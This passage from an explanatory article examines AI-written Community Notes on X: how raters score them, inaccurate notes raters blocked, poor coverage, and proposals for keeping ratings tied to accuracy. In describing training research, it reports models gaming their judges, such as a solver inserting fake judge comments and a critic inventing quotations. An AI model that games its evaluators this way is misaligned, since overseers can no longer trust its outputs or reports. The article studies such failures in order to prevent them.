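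Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings on the bridging algorithm's scale from 0 to 1. Their statistical model accounted for some raters being more generous than others and some notes being better liked. Raters in the political centre gave human notes about 0.785 on average and AI notes 0.104 more. The AI notes' advantage was 0.066 and 0.082 in two other versions of the analysis.

The advantage of AI notes depended on the rater's politics. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, AI notes gained 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.012 among right-leaning ones. AI notes did not lose support on the right, but under bridging, a gain on one side counts for less than a gain on both.

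A stricter comparison, using only contributors who had rated every note on a post, found a slight preference for the AI notes. Scores recalculated from these contributors' ratings averaged 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, and the difference within posts was 0.019. When the same person had rated both an AI and a human note on a post, they gave the two notes identical ratings in 71.0% of pairs, rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

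R Street Institute found a much larger gap. Of the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But it did not compare notes on the same posts. Results also varied widely between AI accounts. Only 31.6% of the verdicts on one account's notes were Helpful, compared with more than 86% for each of the seven most productive accounts.

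The R Street Institute measures quality by the share of favourable verdicts. This measure cannot be used to detect whether raters approve inaccurate notes, because it counts every inaccurate note they approve as a success. Gong and Wu have also published a survey of all AI writers on the platform, which Li and Bakker cite as a descriptive analysis.

### Better sources, more polish or both?

The tags that contributors attach to their ratings suggest why they liked Li and Bakker's AI notes. The table compares AI and human notes on the same posts. Contributors can add the first two tags to Helpful or Somewhat Helpful ratings, and the other four to Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful ones.

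| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for "Incorrect" (p = 0.32). Contributors thought that AI notes had better sources and calmer wording, but those who found fault with a note called it incorrect about as often whether an AI or a human had written it.

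There is some independent support for the impression that the AI writer cited better sources. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites. The AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for people's sources. The service covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of people's, partly because many of the others led to social media. People cited X itself in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% of the AI writer's.

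A page on a reputable website may not support the claim it is cited for. The American Heart Association's website would presumably score well on such a scale, yet its page did not support the vaccine note. The higher ratings reflect better evidence only if the AI writer's links usually back its claims; otherwise, the links just make its notes look better sourced. Neutral wording can also raise ratings, whether or not the note is accurate.

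The "Incorrect" tag cannot show whether AI notes are as accurate as human ones, because a rater who believes a false note has no reason to use it. Suppose 10% of human notes contain an error and raters spot half of those errors, while 20% of AI notes contain an error and raters spot only a quarter of them. Both groups would then attract complaints at about the same rate. The rates would also match if AI notes were as accurate as human ones and their errors were equally easy to spot. To tell these cases apart, fact-checkers would have to examine the notes and their sources without knowing who wrote each note.

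Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after feedback, show more directly which changes raise a score. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions produced up to 5 May 2026. They used GPT-5.5 to classify contributors' suggestions and Grok to judge which ones were incorporated into the next version. They also examined 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion and had scores before and after.

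Revisions that adopted a challenge to the note's main claim gained an extra 0.085 in helpfulness score, and those that adopted a change of formatting or style gained an extra 0.081. Adding context or criticising a source had no statistically clear effect. Verifiable suggestions, such as those with a link, did not lead to larger gains than unverifiable ones.

This fits the idea that polishing a note can raise its score as much as correcting it does, but 285 revisions are too few to rank the types of change. Scores rose most for notes that started low, and some of that rise may be chance, since an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one. The raters also changed, as only 40.9% of those who rated the first version of a note rated the second. De and colleagues did not check whether the revised notes were more accurate.

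Most of these gains had little effect on what the public saw. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones in the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters, about half the number a note needs in practice to become Helpful.

### Errors that raters stopped

Reporters have found many inaccurate AI notes among those never shown to the public. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) examined eight AI accounts in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). One note dated an incident to September 2025, when Donald Trump was president, but placed it "after Trump's presidency ended". Another called him a private citizen while he was in office. Contributors rejected both notes.

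A third note was more consequential. In October 2025, the television channel MSNBC showed video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston, and an AI writer proposed a note claiming that the video dated from 2017. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and the BBC confirmed that the video was recent. The note never became Helpful, so X did not display it publicly, but contributors could see it as a draft and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

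These cases show that raters do catch errors, but not how many they miss. Anyone who follows the news could easily spot the mistakes about Trump, but reporters and raters would find it harder to notice a wrong figure behind a plausible link. Estimating the error rate among displayed notes would also require a random sample of Helpful AI notes, which CJR did not use. Neither Li and Bakker nor R Street Institute checked such a sample for accuracy.

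Raters also reject AI notes that are accurate. In R Street Institute's data, 50.6% of the Not Helpful ratings on AI notes had the tag "Note not needed", compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI writer correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Another gave the right source for a viral clip that its poster had never presented as fact.

In such cases, a low rating reflects poor judgement about what needs correcting. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn a mixture of truth, tone and relevance, and could not separate them unless it also used the tags.

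### Accuracy and coverage

A fact-checking system can be accurate while correcting few misleading posts. Its accuracy depends on how many of the displayed notes are true, and its coverage depends on how many misleading posts receive a displayed note. A stricter threshold for displaying notes can improve accuracy while lowering coverage.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard found that X had left 93.1% of false claims about the elections without a Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had a note, which implies a total of about 188 if the percentage refers to posts. At least four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk, and none of those four had a note.

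An earlier count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, also found poor coverage, with 209 of 283 misleading posts about US elections (74%) displaying no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). Different organisations chose the two samples in different ways, so the figures do not show that coverage got worse after AI writers joined.

Neither figure is strong evidence of whether AI notes are misleading. A post may lack a note because nobody wrote one, or because a proposed note got too few ratings or the two camps disagreed about it.

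In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) documented a case where disagreement was the main obstacle. After the primary on 2 June, posts claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, the conservative challenger. The Associated Press's automated feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

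Contributors and AI writers proposed 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of those notes correctly debunked it, and 13 notes came entirely from AI writers. Most of the correct notes had plenty of ratings, and the county's official results were public. None of the 60 notes reached Helpful status, although the posts had about 25 million views in total.

The system also stopped the inaccurate notes on those posts. Eight notes argued that the false claim was true. On one of the most viral posts, X's Collaborative Note initially supported the rumour, because Grok had confirmed that the screenshot was genuine without finding out why it showed no votes for Pratt. The draft looked well sourced because it cited NBC News and Wikipedia. Grok later corrected it.

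In this case, ratings did not separate accurate notes from inaccurate ones at all. X displayed no false notes, so anyone checking only the displayed notes would have found no errors, but readers saw no correction either.

More writers can help where nobody has written a note. De and colleagues report that 76.5% of the 10,600 posts with a collaborative note had no other note. The posts about Pratt already had an average of two notes each, so more drafts would have done little unless they persuaded raters who had rejected the earlier ones.

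## What could keep ratings tied to accuracy?

Changing how X counts ratings would not by itself make published notes more accurate. Laprevotte has proposed that X publish a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several already published notes on eight measures of support and opposition. Among 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. But the rule uses only ratings, so it would also publish a false note that both camps liked.

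Keeping ratings tied to accuracy requires information that the ratings do not contain. Contributors could get it before they rate a note, developers could build it into training, or X could check notes separately from the ratings.

### Showing raters the evidence

Li and colleagues suggested giving contributors AI tools that check a note's claims, so that contributors rely less on how persuasive the note sounds. They acknowledged that these tools could make the same mistakes as AI note writers.

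Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a tool of this kind at Google DeepMind. Paid raters without special training judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers varied how much of this the raters saw and compared the results on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, and where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

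Showing raters only the assistant's search results and quotations worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached about 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

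In a later round, quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Many of the raters had more practice by then, and unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Experienced Community Notes contributors might likewise gain little from such help.

The tool could open the page a note cites and display the passage closest to the note's claim. That would save contributors time, but a badly chosen passage would mislead everyone who saw it. Bridging could not filter out the error, because contributors in both camps would have seen the same passage.

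### Letting two models argue

Li and colleagues also proposed a debate in which one model attacks a note and its sources, another defends them, and the contributor decides which model is right. They hope a falsehood will be easier to expose than to defend.

In an early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story they could not read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after one person argued for an assigned answer. When AI systems did the arguing instead, debate had no clear advantage (78% versus 80%), partly because the AI debaters quoted the story poorly.

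Two later experiments used stronger models and people who often started with a mistaken belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technological developments as their topic. In both experiments, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

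| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that when an adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of them still gave it afterwards. Among people with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%.

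But debate can easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% with a wrong one. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate than they were with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful where nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or where someone has optimised it to persuade.

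The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is also uncertain. The percentages imply that only 92 people were in the debate condition and 80 had a single adviser, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added nothing, which suits Community Notes because its contributors rate notes separately.

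Time is a bigger obstacle. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged about 11 minutes, while the R Street Institute assumes 1.5 minutes for a rating. Jain and colleagues ran the closest test of a quick version, in which raters saw one argument for each verdict side by side. The arguments neither helped nor harmed the raters, perhaps because the raters ignored them.

### Adding a critic to the training

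Debate can also take place during training, with a model as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published the main test in August. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge takes the place of human raters. Each round of their debate training had four steps:

1. A model writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
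2. The same model, now playing a critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge model, which never changes, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. Training then updates the model in both roles.

If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The correct answers are used only to measure the result, not in training.

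Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers of note writers have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

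The critic caused problems of its own. Without a word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because only successful attacks earned a reward.

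A critic for fact checks might similarly learn to criticise accurate notes. It would also need a judge that can tell a sound objection from a false one, which is harder for a news claim than for an arithmetic problem. A reward model trained on existing Community Notes ratings would be poorly suited to this, because contributors gave those ratings without reading a critique. X would first have to collect ratings from people who had read one.

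### Rating after the outcome is known

People often rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating until after a simulated outcome. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and in their main example the model is a shopping assistant:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products.
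2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, including whether the product meets the requirement.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such conversations in the light of their outcomes and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to produce conversations of the preferred kind.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Under RLHS, the simulated outcome of a purchase does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

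Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. In the table, true utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
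| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 with Liang and colleagues' method, compared with 0.43 after ordinary RLHF.

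Readers of a fact check may never learn that it was wrong. A buyer is disappointed when a television turns out to lack 8K resolution, but a reader who is given a false date for a flood photograph faces no such consequence. Simulating the outcome would mean asking a model whether the note is true, which is itself an AI fact check.

Some claims, such as vote counts and early reports of casualties, can later be checked against official figures. X could ask contributors to rate notes on these claims again once the figures are out, and developers could train on the later ratings. Most notes in the training data would still have only their original ratings.

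### A check that ratings cannot offset

X could instead check each note's sources and subtract a fixed amount, say 0.2, from the helpfulness score of any note that fails. The flooded-airport note with the wrong date scored 0.48 with 20 ratings, so it would fall to 0.28 and stay hidden. With 100 ratings and the same 90% approval, it would score 0.64 before the deduction and 0.44 after, so X would display it despite the failed check.

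A gate avoids this by hiding every note that fails, however high its score. The figures below are invented. They start from the earlier hypothetical case, in which optimisation raised both pass rates and errors, leaving 200 accurate and 30 inaccurate notes on display. In this example, the gate wrongly blocks 5% of the accurate notes.

| Invented case | Accurate notes displayed | Inaccurate notes displayed | Inaccurate share |
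|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 200 | 30 | 13% |
| Gate stops 80% of the inaccurate notes | 190 | 6 | 3.1% |
| Gate stops 40% of the inaccurate notes | 190 | 18 | 8.7% |

The last row shows what might happen if the checker tends to miss the same errors as contributors. A checker's accuracy on ordinary notes could therefore be a poor guide to its value, because the errors it needs to catch are the ones the raters have already missed.

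Wu and colleagues built a gate of this kind for health notes. A note must pass their two source checks before a model judges whether it is helpful. Of the notes that contributors had rated Helpful, 73.2% passed all three stages, compared with 5.5% of Not Helpful notes.

Three graduate students reviewed 100 of GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether notes misrepresented their sources, and a majority of them accepted 99. This probably overstates GPT-4.1's reliability, because the students saw each verdict and its reasoning before judging it. GPT-4.1 also seems to have received only one 512-token passage from each source, the one most similar to the post. It could have wrongly decided that a note misrepresented its source when the support was elsewhere on the page, and any reviewers who saw only that passage would not have noticed.

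X already blocks drafts that fail its check on screenshots, but only its own drafts on posts with images or video. Extending a source check to text-only posts would be a small change. If developers then trained their AI writers to pass it, the writers might learn to exploit it, much as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned behaviour that the filters missed.

### Auditing a random sample

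An audit is harder to exploit because neither the writer nor the developer knows which notes it will cover. Fact-checkers would judge a random sample of Helpful notes without knowing who wrote them, and the developer would not use the results in training.

An audit could work with several hundred notes per writer. If auditors found 20 inaccurate notes among 400, the true error rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 6%, they would need about 750 notes from each of two writers. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that X's Community Writer produced Helpful notes on roughly 3,600 posts in four weeks of June 2026, so there would be enough to sample.

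An audit comes too late to stop any particular false note, but it could change what developers aim for if X based a writer's daily quota partly on audited accuracy rather than on hit rate alone. Auditors should also sample rejected and undecided notes to find out whether the ratings had improved accuracy.

### Who would decide what is accurate?

Any accuracy judge risks bringing back the central control that Community Notes was meant to avoid. Li and colleagues worry that AI could turn the system into "a new version of top-down fact-checking" that many people do not trust. Whoever chose the checker's model, instructions and acceptable sources would gain power over what readers see. On X, that would presumably be the company, whose owner has posted false claims about elections.

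The checker could also be wrong when it matters most. Grok at first supported the rumour about Spencer Pratt's missing votes in the Los Angeles election. If X had used Grok to screen notes that day, it might have blocked correct notes and approved false ones.

Wu and colleagues oppose judging helpfulness by human votes alone. They propose that models do a consistent first check while people provide oversight and social context. They also reject full automation for health claims and consider human verification of the evidence essential.

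There is a trade-off between accuracy and human control. Jain and colleagues achieved their best accuracy, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and leaving the other cases to a majority vote of people who had seen the AI's evidence. The AI alone reached 87.7%, and a majority vote of unaided people reached 80.6%. But the AI decided about 85% of the cases in the best arrangement, and Li and colleagues don't want it to have that kind of authority.

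A checker could show contributors the relevant passage without giving its verdict. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, this format did no harm when the AI was wrong. It would preserve contributors' authority but protect readers less well, because contributors could still approve a false note.

A stronger version would let a failed check delay a note but not reject it. X could then ask contributors from both camps to open the source and say whether it supports the note, which one of the existing rating tags already covers. People would still make the decision, but they would answer a narrower question than whether the note is helpful. The delay would be a drawback, because notes often arrive too late already.
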